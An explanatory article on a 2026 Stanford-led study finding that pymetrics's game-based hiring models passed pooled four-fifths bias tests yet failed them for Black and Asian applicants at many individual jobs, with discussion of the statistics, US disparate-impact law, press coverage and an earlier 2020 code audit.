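# How AI hiring tools can pass bias audits and still disadvantage applicants by race: the 2026 Stanford-led study

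## How AI screening works and how US law tests it for bias

AI hiring tools score or sort job applicants before a recruiter looks at them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had scored for 156 employers. When they pooled all the applications, the vendor's recommendations passed the usual US test for racial bias. When they took each job separately, the recommendations failed the test for Black applicants in about one job in ten and for Asian applicants in about one in twenty.

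### Where screening sits in hiring

Large employers usually fill a job in stages. Screening removes many of the applicants, recruiters interview some of those who remain, and a manager makes the offer. Employers automate screening mainly because they receive too many applications for people to read. A position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. Rishi Bommasani, in an interview with Smith (2026), *Q&A*, cited World Economic Forum figures of over 3 million applications to Google in 2024 and 220.5 million to the Indian government between 2014 and 2022.

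At this scale, a bad score from the software very likely means rejection, even though nobody at the employer has formally decided yet. Rejection is less likely to follow when there are few applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which people ranked in the bottom half still reached the short list between 18 and 31% of the time.

The simplest screening software applies a fixed rule, such as a required degree or three years of experience. Résumé rankers order applicants by how well their documents match the job, often with a model trained on earlier applicants or employees. Amazon came close to deploying a hiring tool that had learned a bias against women from its training data. In a recorded video interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera, and software can score the answers. HireVue, a vendor best known for such interviews, had over 60% of the Fortune 100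 among its customers in May 2023. Other vendors test applicants directly. They used to give personality questionnaires on a computer, but some, including pymetrics, now use short games, on the theory that what people do is better evidence of their traits than what they report about themselves.

Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They cite *Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent*, a 2021 report by Fuller and colleagues for Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. In the interview, Bommasani instead credits the figure to the World Economic Forum and applies it to employers in general. Either way, it counts employers that use some automated system to filter or rank applications, which could include a rule that discards everyone without a degree. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many employers use machine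 learning, and it doesn't measure how many applicants the software turns away.

### How pymetrics builds and uses a model

Employers that use pymetrics send applicants to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games, 12 of which are the same for every job. In one, players pop balloons, which is meant to measure their tolerance for risk. Others relate to processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. The software turns each applicant's play into a long list of measurements. The scoring model receives only these measurements, not the applicant's résumé, name, race or gender. If the employer allows it, pymetrics separately asks applicants for demographic information, which makes it possible to compare results by race later.

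The games produce one set of measurements per person, which pymetrics stores and reuses if that person applies to another of its clients within 330 days.

To build a model for a role, pymetrics needs game results from at least 50 people who already work in that role. These are the positive examples, and random profiles from pymetrics' database serve as the negative ones. A machine learning program then looks for patterns of play that separate the two groups. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as positive examples.

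The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position. Some clients preferred to see results in three colors or five tiers, but Bommasani and colleagues used the two-way split between "recommend" and "do not recommend" because pymetrics had used it in its own published research and advised them to use it too.

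A high score therefore means that someone plays the games like the chosen employees and unlike a random person in the database. How well the score predicts job performance depends on which employees the firm picked and whether the games measure anything the job requires. The study had no outside data to check either.

Such a model can favor some racial groups even if no one gives it data on race. Suppose a firm's current staff come mostly from a few groups, and groups differ somewhat, on average, in how they play the games. A model trained to find people who resemble the staff will then favor some groups over others. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, suspects that something like this happened, and repeats a friend's remark that risk aversion looks very different to someone at the poverty line. But the study contains no causal evidence, and its data do not include the racial makeup of the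 workforces on which pymetrics trained its models. The company also knew of this risk and aimed to remove bias from each model.

Harver, another seller of hiring assessments, bought pymetrics in August 2022. On its page about the purchase, Harver describes adding pymetrics's behavioral assessments to its own behavioral, cognitive and personality tests, for both professional and hourly jobs. It is unclear whether Harver still sells the games as a separate product or in their original form. The study covers applications from December 2018 to December 2022, so its results may not hold for Harver's current products.

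### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against employment discrimination. An employer can violate it in two ways. In *disparate treatment*, the employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race or another protected trait, for example by setting aside applications with names that sound Black. In *disparate impact*, the employer applies a neutral-looking requirement, such as a minimum height, to everyone, but the requirement excludes one group much more than another. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, and the employer can defend the requirement by showing that the job calls for it.

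A tool that scores games without seeing an applicant's race mostly raises the second kind of question, for which the relevant evidence is the tool's results for each group. *Title VII and AI* (2023) is guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. It discusses how existing rules may apply to selection tools that use AI, but it does not have the force of law.

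### The four-fifths rule

The usual test for those results is older than the software. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), so that federal agencies would judge hiring tests by one set of principles. The arithmetic is short enough to fit on a worksheet, and Metropolitan Council's *Instructions for Adverse Impact Analysis Worksheets* (2024) reduce it to four steps. First, divide the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied, which gives the group's *selection rate*. Next, find the group with the highest rate. Then divide every other group's rate by that highest rate:

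$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

The final step is to check whether any ratio falls below four-fifths, or 0.8. If a tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75. Because that is below 0.8, it is a warning sign of *adverse impact*, the Guidelines' term for a substantially lower selection rate that disadvantages a group.

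Small numbers can produce a low ratio by luck. For this reason Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant, which they check with a standard test for comparing two proportions:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ is the selection rate of the most-selected group, $s_2$ is the selection rate of the group in question, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants in each, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The gap counts as significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. If the two groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

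In the earlier example, with rates of 60% and 45%, the gap is significant if each group has 100 applicants, because $z$ is about 2.1. With 40 in each group, the impact ratio is still 0.75, but $z$ drops to about 1.3 and the gap could reasonably be due to chance. With very large groups, even a small gap can be significant. If a tool recommends 60% of one group and 57% of another, with 10,000 applicants in each, $z$ is above 4 even though the impact ratio is 0.95, well above 0.8. In the study, a position shows adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant.

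Computer scientists and practitioners have since adopted the four-fifths ratio as a measure of whether a tool complies with the law, as Raghavan and Kim observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (2026). But under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies will only "generally" treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on very few people, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual. An employer can also justify a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job.

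### Why the Guidelines look at each job

Calculating an impact ratio requires deciding which applications to count together. The Guidelines group them by job in their section on records, *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016 edition). Employers with more than 100 employees should keep information "for each job" on whether the selection process has an adverse impact. They should check at least once a year for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force or of the applicable workforce. Smaller employers may keep simpler records, but these also list the people hired for each job.

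One reason for this choice is that employers make hiring decisions one position at a time, as Bana told Smith. The choice also fits the Guidelines. Under them, an employer whose process has an adverse impact should provide evidence that the test predicts or reflects performance in the work. A test of planning ability might work well for choosing project managers but be useless for choosing warehouse packers. An employer that measured impact across both jobs together would have no single job against which to justify the result.

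Pooling can also hide a disparity altogether. Bana describes a model that favors a group for warehouse work and disfavors it for finance. With invented numbers, and 100 applicants of each race for each job, it might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
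| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled figures are equal, but each job fails the four-fifths rule by a statistically significant margin. White applicants are disadvantaged for the warehouse job and Black applicants for the finance job. The extra recommendations at the warehouse don't help a Black applicant who wants the finance job.

In 1978 the typical case was a single employer with its own test. A vendor with many clients can calculate one ratio over all of them, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that using this figure alone is an improper or at least incomplete reading of the federal standard. The Guidelines do let agencies consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure "used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere," when the numbers for a job are too small to be reliable. An employer could reasonably rely on this to add up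 two or three years of hiring for one job, but it would be much harder to justify merging unrelated jobs at 156 companies, many of which drew plenty of applicants on their own.

The Guidelines also help employers by having agencies look first at the result of the whole selection process for a job, called the "bottom line." A screening tool is only one part of that process. If the people finally hired show no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine the separate steps, though they make exceptions, for instance where a step helps to continue a pattern of job assignments that earlier discrimination created. The study covers pymetrics's recommendations and has no data on who was hired, so the bottom line for a position that fails at the screening step could be better or worse.

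The EEOC may soon drop the Uniform Guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because, in its view, they use disparate-impact liability to encourage employers to consider race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment and moves away from disparate impact, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*, whose title refers to a separate set of guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw the agency's interpretive portions of the Uniform Guidelines from January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according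 to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Former agency leaders dispute the Justice Department's reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, they cite years of Supreme Court decisions under which Title VII's provisions on disparate treatment and disparate impact can both be enforced as written. Withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal those provisions, and the EEOC says it would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

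## The Stanford-led study: one vendor's recommendations, job by job

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Sarah Bana of Chapman University and Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University share equal credit for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which they wrote with the Stanford computer scientists Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang. They posted it on May 26, 2026. A month later they presented it in Montréal at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). Part of the paper concerns applicants whom the software rejects for every job they apply for. The researchers also checked whether, at each job, the software recommended some racial groups much less often than others.

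### The records and the terms of access

The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics scored the applications with 555 models, so many positions shared a model. More than half of the employers were in North America, and about half had annual revenue above $5 billion. The jobs ranged from entry level to director. Most were white-collar, though about one application in eight was for a job moving materials by hand, as in a warehouse.

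Earlier researchers had much less data. Bana told Smith that she had seen papers about a single firm's hiring tool, and a few that looked at one to three positions. Some economists send fictitious applications to employers and count the replies, but they can't see what any screening software did. Records from inside a vendor are more useful because a model applies the same criteria to everyone. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate-impact law therefore suits algorithms better than it suits the human recruiters it was written for, but that plaintiffs lack the data.

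pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, under a contract that Bommasani and colleagues print in an appendix. The company had 30 days to read a draft before publication. It could make the researchers delete its confidential information, and it could hold up publication for another 30 days to file a patent application, but it could not change or veto the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper describe its efforts. The paper describes none.

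The same contract makes the results hard to check. The researchers may not share the data, their access ended on December 31, 2025, and the university had to delete its copy within 24 hours of the end of the contract term. Bommasani and colleagues have published their code, but anyone would need the vendor's permission to run it on the same records.

### What makes a position fail

The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had reported their race. A position failed for a group if it showed adverse impact against that group under the two-part test described earlier.

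Testing hundreds of positions creates a problem of its own. If each of 772 tests had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 19 alarms would go off even if every group had the same chance of a recommendation everywhere. To limit this, the researchers applied the *Benjamini-Hochberg correction*. It starts from the p-value of each test, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two groups really had equal chances. It ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

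$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The first $k$ results then count as significant. With 772 tests, the smallest p-value passes on its own only if it is below about 0.00006, while the hundredth smallest needs to be below about 0.006. The procedure aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the significant results, on average.

Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the question. Estimates of how common failing positions are should be corrected, as the paper's main figures are. An employer with a single position has run one test, so it has no reason to correct for the other 771. Bommasani and colleagues say the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose individual employers to investigate.

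The correction doesn't address another source of false alarms. The comparison group at each position is whichever group had the highest rate there, and the highest of several rates is often partly due to luck. The $z$ test assumes that the comparison group was chosen in advance, so it flags small positions slightly too often. This matters less for the large positions, which account for most of the affected applications.

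### Results by race and gender

Across all positions combined, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above 0.8. The ratio for Asian applicants was 0.91. The vendor had reported a similar pooled result, and the researchers don't dispute its arithmetic.

Position by position, the results look like this:

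| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions failing | Failing before correction | Group's applications that went to failing positions | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 | 17 | 0.82% | 1,519 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 | 46 | 1.56% | 647 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 | 75 | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 | 136 | 25.87% | 11,513 |

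10.6% of the positions tested failed the test for Black applicants, and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test Black applicants' results, so it is unknown whether the rest would pass.

The 82 positions that failed for Black applicants are about a tenth of those tested, but they drew 39,986 Black applications, more than a quarter of the total. They averaged nearly 490 each, compared with at most about 200 for all tested positions. About 19 of the 82 account for 80% of the affected applications. Curry (2026), in *Stanford Study*, concludes that the bias was concentrated in the busiest jobs, or in jobs that attracted more Black and Asian applicants. That may be true, but the significance test would produce some of this pattern anyway, because it rarely flags a position with few Black applicants. Some small positions with equally bad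 ratios have probably passed because they had too few Black applicants.

The *shortfall* is the number of extra applications that the models would have recommended if, at each failing position, they had recommended the group at the same rate as the most-selected group:

$$\text{shortfall} = \sum_{\text{failing positions}} n \times (s_{\text{top}} - s)$$

Here $n$ is the group's number of applications to the position, $s$ is its selection rate there, and $s_{\text{top}}$ is the rate of the most-selected group. For Black applicants the total is 11,513. Dividing that by the 39,986 applications gives an average gap of 29 percentage points at these positions. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives 25 points. The gaps would be much smaller if the positions had only just missed the 0.8 line. If the top group's rate were 60%, for example, a group could fail with a gap of just over 12 points.

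HR Dive points out that the shortfall is larger in absolute numbers for Asian applicants than for Black applicants, and NextShark's *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* leads with the Asian shortfall. That number is larger mainly because the data contain about five times as many applications from Asian applicants as from Black applicants. As a share of each group's applications, however, the shortfall is 3.75% for Asian applicants and 7.45% for Black applicants.

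Gender alone made little difference, with 17 positions failing for women and one for men. But when the researchers split each racial group by gender, some of the percentages rose sharply. The 56 positions that failed for Black women drew 43.8% of Black women's applications, and the 71 that failed for Black men drew 35.4% of Black men's.

Across all positions, the models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men, 53.0% against 52.0%, so this doesn't seem to reflect an extra penalty for Black women. The comparison has changed. Each group is now compared with whichever of eight narrower groups, such as white women or Asian men, has the highest recommendation rate, and the highest of eight rates will usually be above the highest of four. Together, Black women and men sent about 59,900 applications to positions that failed for their own group, about 20,000 more than in the analysis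 by race alone. Some large positions that had passed for Black applicants as a whole must therefore have failed under the narrower comparison. The headline percentages depend quite heavily on whether a few large positions fall above or below 0.8.

### Two ways to hide a failing job

Pooling can hide a failing job by *cancellation*, where a group does badly at one job and well at another. The invented warehouse and finance jobs earlier showed an extreme case, in which each job failed for a different group. Cancellation can also be milder and affect only one group's results:

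| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 of 400 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.86 |
| B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 360 of 600 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |

Job B fails for Black applicants by a wide margin, with a $z$ of about 4.6. Job A favors Black applicants, but not by enough to fail for white applicants. When the two jobs are pooled, both groups have the same rate.

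Pooling can also hide a disparity by *dilution*, even when no job favors the disadvantaged group. Suppose there are ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the software recommends 60% of the white applicants for every job. It also recommends 60% of the Black applicants for nine of the jobs, but only 36% for the tenth, which gives that job a ratio of 0.6. Across all ten jobs, the software recommends 576 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 white applicants, for a pooled ratio of 0.96. Five of the ten jobs would need a ratio of 0.6 for the pooled ratio to fall to 0.8.

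Because of this dilution, a vendor can improve its pooled ratio by signing up new clients whose jobs show no gap, even if the results for the failing job don't change.

The first example also helps explain a discrepancy in Bommasani and colleagues' paper. The pooled selection rates imply a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, but the tables give an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839, which a note describes as a "microaverage across positions." The researchers probably calculated the ratio at each position, against the most-selected group there, and then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to positions with more applications. The figure for white applicants supports this reading. They have the highest pooled rate, so their pooled ratio would be exactly 1, but the table gives 0.962.

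In the example with jobs A and B, Black applicants have a ratio of 1 at job A, where they are the most-selected group, and 0.67 at job B. Weighted by their 400 and 200 applications, these ratios average 0.89. White applicants average 0.93. Both averages are below 1 even though the pooled rates are equal, because a group's ratio is below 1 at every job where another group is selected at a higher rate, and it can't be above 1 at other jobs to compensate. This kind of average is better than a pooled ratio at detecting gaps that run in opposite directions. It still hides failing positions, since the average of 0.839 is above the 0.8 threshold.

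### Which of the two happened at pymetrics

The public explanations of the study rely on cancellation to explain the result. The authors' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), uses the warehouse and finance example, which Bana told Smith was "roughly the pattern we found." NextShark gives the same explanation.

The published tables fit dilution better. If the models had often strongly favored Black applicants at some jobs and disfavored them at others, many positions should have failed the test for white applicants. Only four did, or 17 without the correction. The white shortfall is 1,519 applications, compared with about 40,800 for Black and Asian applicants together. The pooled rates for white and Black applicants also still differ by 5.8 percentage points in the same direction, though that gap is too small to fail the test.

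That gap is about the size dilution would produce. Black applicants were 29 points behind the most-selected group at the failing positions, which drew 26% of their applications. Averaged over all their applications, that comes to 7.45 points. The failing positions alone could therefore produce a pooled gap a point or two larger than the actual one. The difference might come from jobs that mildly favored Black applicants, as job A does. Or Black applicants might have applied more often to jobs with high selection rates for everyone, or the most-selected group at a failing position might not always have been white. The tables don't show which of these occurred, and none of these effects would need to be large.

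The breakdown by occupation gives another way to check. The counts below are after the correction, and the ratios are the averages across positions:

| Occupation | Black applicants: average ratio | Black applicants: positions failing | Asian applicants: average ratio | Asian applicants: positions failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.873 | 5 of 34 | 0.897 | 0 of 36 |
| Business and financial operations | 0.834 | 16 of 115 | 0.876 | 10 of 140 |
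| Computer and mathematical | 0.809 | 8 of 48 | 0.847 | 7 of 61 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.646 | 2 of 8 | 0.790 | 1 of 10 |
| Legal | 0.821 | 2 of 11 | 0.816 | 1 of 12 |
| Sales | 0.937 | 2 of 64 | 0.874 | 1 of 68 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.828 | 3 of 41 | 0.810 | 2 of 43 |
| Other occupations | 0.843 | 0 of 26 | 0.927 | 1 of 28 |
| No occupation recorded | 0.838 | 44 of 425 | 0.875 | 24 of 485 |

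The table has no line for warehouse work, so any warehouse jobs with a recorded occupation must be under "other occupations." If the models had favored Black applicants for those jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants on that line should be close to 1. It is 0.843, compared with 0.906 for white applicants. Finance looks more like the authors' example, with 16 of 115 positions failing, but the table doesn't show the models favoring Black applicants for warehouse work.

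More than half of the positions that failed for Black applicants have no occupation recorded, which limits what a breakdown by occupation can show. Architecture and engineering is the only occupation group whose average falls below 0.8, and it contains very few positions. In the other groups, the averages hid the failures, so an auditor who reported separate figures for finance, computing and sales would have passed all three.

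### How games can stand in for race

Most earlier research on hiring bias looks at cues in résumés, such as a name like Jamal or having captained the college softball team. pymetrics's models received no such cues, so the disparities must have another source. Bommasani told Smith that the measurements from the games are "unevenly distributed across racial groups," and the models pass this unevenness on to their recommendations. A measurement that carries information about race is a *proxy* for it.

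A small difference in scores can produce a substantial difference in pass rates. Suppose that two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A random member of the first group would outscore a random member of the second only about 58% of the time. But a cutoff that passes 60% of the first group passes about 48% of the second, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.80. A stricter cutoff that passes only the top 20% of the first group passes about 13% of the second, and the ratio drops to 0.63. On these assumptions, a pymetrics client that received results in tiers and interviewed only applicants in the highest one would have seen a wider gap than the study measured.

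Nobody has shown which games, if any, behave like this. Bana suspects that some do, and thinks this kind of bias is hard to remove without explicitly adjusting the trained models. Perhaps pymetrics's adjustments worked on the people in its test data but not on actual applicants. The researchers could not test this because they could not see how pymetrics developed the models. Jurafsky told Stanford University that the researchers do not know what causes the disparities or which kinds of algorithm produce them.

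A proxy for race can also be a fair measure of something the job needs. If a game measured planning ability, planning mattered for the job, and groups differed in that ability because of unequal schooling, the model would have an adverse impact and still be useful to the employer. The study had no outside data to check for this. Bommasani and colleagues rightly say that the lack of data doesn't weaken their finding of adverse impact, which concerns only selection rates. But without it they can't say whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well, and so whether any employer broke the law.

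### How far the results reach

The study covers one vendor, pymetrics, whose unusual product screens applicants with games. Games are a popular screening method but not the dominant one, as HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* notes, and the researchers caution that résumé screening may behave differently. A recruiter complains in a blog post, placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]*, that the paper opens with the market share of HireVue, a different company with a different product, and that many readers then applied the results to the whole industry. The complaint is fair as far as the failure rates go. One job in ten failed at pymetrics, but the rate at another vendor could be different. The arithmetic of pooling does carry over, because it works the same way for any vendor with many clients.

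The same post calls pymetrics's tool "biased and unvalidated." "Unvalidated" goes too far, because the researchers did not try to validate the tool, and the lack of a result isn't evidence that it fails.

The data also end in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, so they predate the hiring tools that vendors have since built on large language models.

The missing data on race are a more serious limitation. About 60% of applicants have no race recorded, either because their employer didn't let pymetrics ask or because they chose not to answer. The researchers expect that their results understate the problem. This is almost certainly true of the totals, because the counts leave out some affected applicants and positions with too few answers were never tested. The percentages, however, could be too low or too high. Employers that allowed the question may have watched their results more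 closely than the others did, which would make the true failure rate higher than 10.6%. If the people who answered were unusual in some other way, the true rate could just as easily be lower.

Only about a third of applicants with a known country were in the United States. India came next, and the most common city was London. Title VII doesn't cover most hiring outside the United States, so it probably doesn't apply to some of the positions that failed its test. Bana raised the same objection to earlier research on the vendor, which included overseas positions. The racial categories are also American, and "Asian" can describe both a Californian and someone applying in Mumbai. If a position drew applicants from several countries, a gap between Asian and white applicants could partly reflect differences between countries in how people play the games. The paper doesn't break down the failing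 positions by country.

The study doesn't show how recruiters would have treated the same applicants, so it can't show whether the software made things better or worse. The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI claims that AI screening tools "increase racial bias," but the data don't support the word "increase." The closest thing to a human comparison in the paper is an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 7% of the positions in that experiment discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. That 7% and the study's 10.6% measure different things. The economists gave otherwise similar applicants different names, so a gap in replies was due to the name. The pymetrics applicants were real people who differed in many ways, and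 the models never saw their names.

### What the press reported

Most of the coverage reported the main finding correctly, but one error spread widely. The study found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the software discriminated against their group. The summary for Stanford HAI misreported this as "26% of Black applicants", and Stanford University, HR Brew and HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* repeated the mistake. The correct share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.70%, and for Asian applicants it is 18.53%, not 15%. The error slightly understates the finding.

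The word "discriminated" is more misleading. The models recommended many Black applicants even for failing positions, so applying to one doesn't mean losing out there. The shortfall, 7.45% of Black applications, is closer to a count of changed outcomes. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, warned its readers that the study did not find that 25% of Black applicants suffered discrimination.

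Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives both figures correctly in the text, but its headline includes "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias." The article also applies the 10.62% to all jobs in the data, although it covers only the 772 that the researchers could test. The Financial Times' *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring* makes the same mistake with "one in 10." It also describes the models as looking for people who resemble an employer's top employees, but the training examples were whichever current employees the employer had chosen. HR Dive counts the applications correctly but reports that the researchers used one algorithm for all positions. The researchers only studied the output of the 555 models that pymetrics had already run.

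Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to requests for comment from the Financial Times or Fortune, and does not appear to have answered the study publicly since. Harver (2022) called pymetrics "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments" when it bought the company. In *Fair Hiring in 2026*, a general guide written before the study came out, Harver tells employers that vendors should be able to demonstrate "ongoing adverse impact monitoring." Former pymetrics clients could use such figures, because the paper does not name any of the 156 employers, and a company that used the games between 2018 and 2022 can't tell from it whether any of the failing positions were its own.

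## The 2020 source-code audit that pymetrics passed

In summer 2020, four computer scientists from Northeastern University examined pymetrics's source code to check its models for racial bias. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that pymetrics tested its models for adverse impact as it claimed to, and that the models met the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues presented the audit at the 2021 FAccT conference in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, this time with four pymetrics employees as co-authors. The audit's findings are compatible with the Stanford-led study's, because the auditors studied what pymetrics did before it released a model, while the Stanford-led study covers what happened once people applied.

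### Access, payment and the right to publish

The university and the company signed a contract in March 2020 that limited the audit to one claim, that pymetrics's training process produces models that satisfy the four-fifths rule as pymetrics interprets it.

pymetrics spent a day explaining its methods to the auditors and gave them internal manuals and source code. The code came in eight notebooks, which are files in which a data scientist runs a program step by step and keeps the results. One was a blank template. Six came from recent client projects. pymetrics picked five of these at random and added the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The last notebook came from another finished project and included its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. Bommasani and colleagues describe the audit as covering seven models, but the auditors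 had the data to retrain and retest only one. For the other six they had the code and whatever pymetrics's staff had recorded. They also watched a data scientist train, test and release a model, and otherwise assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith.

pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university. The summary of the auditors' report describes the payment as "up-front," although the body explains that it came in installments over the summer. All of it arrived before the auditors delivered their findings, and none of it depended on the result. They could publish what they found, even if it was unfavorable, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They did not tell the company in advance which tests they would run.

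### How pymetrics tried to remove bias from a model

pymetrics trained each model to tell a client's chosen employees apart from a sample of past players. For the bias test it held back another set of people, the *bias group*. These were past players who had volunteered their race and gender, usually more than 10,000 of them, with equal numbers from each racial group. A data scientist ran each candidate model on the bias group and calculated the impact ratio of the lowest-passing group, which had to be at least 0.8 for race and for gender.

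pymetrics applied the test at two cutoffs, because it often sorted applicants into three tiers. The usual cutoffs were the 50th percentile of scores, where "recommended" began, and the 70th, where "highly recommended" began.

If a model failed, pymetrics retrained it with a different selection of measurements from the games (the audited code had 64). For example, if a measurement of risk-taking helped to pick out the client's employees but also lowered one group's scores, the software could try leaving it out. It searched many combinations for one that predicted well and passed the test. In the project that the auditors could rerun, pymetrics had settled on a model with 44 measurements. If no combination passed, pymetrics asked the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, and if that didn't help, it released no model.

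Race influenced the models even though it was never an input, because pymetrics used the bias group's answers to decide which measurements could stay in a model.

### The five checks

The auditors first read the code that calculates the ratio and found no errors. The code covered the seven categories the EEOC uses, five for race and ethnicity and two for gender. The auditors also confirmed that the training data contained no race or gender and no obvious substitutes for them, such as zip codes.

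The auditors next tried to trick the system into accepting a biased model. They imagined a dishonest client that might supply only white men as its examples of good employees, or have one person play the games 50 times and present the results as 50 people. They built false data of this kind, including sets with too many white men. Every path through the code led to the bias test, and every attempt failed. Sometimes the software found no model that met the four-fifths rule and stopped. At other times it found a compliant model despite the skewed data.

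This result is relevant to the suspicion that models in the Stanford-led study favored some groups because they had learned from unrepresentative staff. The bias test could catch such a model if the bias showed up among the people in the bias group.

A careless or dishonest data scientist could still have skipped the test, because nothing in the software prevented it and pymetrics's servers did not retest models when they arrived. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which the data scientist had to fill in and a colleague had to review. The auditors judged this a reasonable safeguard.

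In the last check, the auditors examined how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others, so more of their data was filled in this way. The auditors deleted known values to test how well the median and six other methods restored them, and the median did worst. But when they repeated the bias test with gaps filled more accurately, the ratio hardly changed, and the model still passed at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile.

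The auditors also produced some of the best public evidence that the games carry information about race. They compared all 64 measurements across each of the ten possible pairs of racial groups, for a total of 640 comparisons. Depending on the statistical test, 112 or 214 of these showed a significant difference. This shows that pymetrics had racial differences to remove, but not how large they were, because with more than 10,000 players even a small difference can be statistically significant.

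### What the auditors left out

The audit's largest omission was that it did not examine whether the games predict job performance. In HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), Wilson said he did not feel "entirely qualified" to judge this because he is not a cognitive scientist. pymetrics showed the auditors a confidential presentation on its validation work, and the auditors urged the company to publish the results. Frida Polli, then the company's chief executive, told HR Brew that a validation study was under review at a journal.

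A tool can pass the four-fifths test and still be useless for choosing employees. If pymetrics had recommended applicants by lottery, every racial group would have passed at about the same rate. If the tool fails the test for a particular job, the employer needs evidence of validity to defend using it, and the audit provides none.

The auditors agreed in advance not to question pymetrics's choice of the four-fifths rule or its racial categories, and not to test groups defined by both race and gender, such as Black women. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics had been interested in exploring these groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have exposed it to legal challenge. In the later Stanford-led study, Black women had the highest share of applications going to failing positions.

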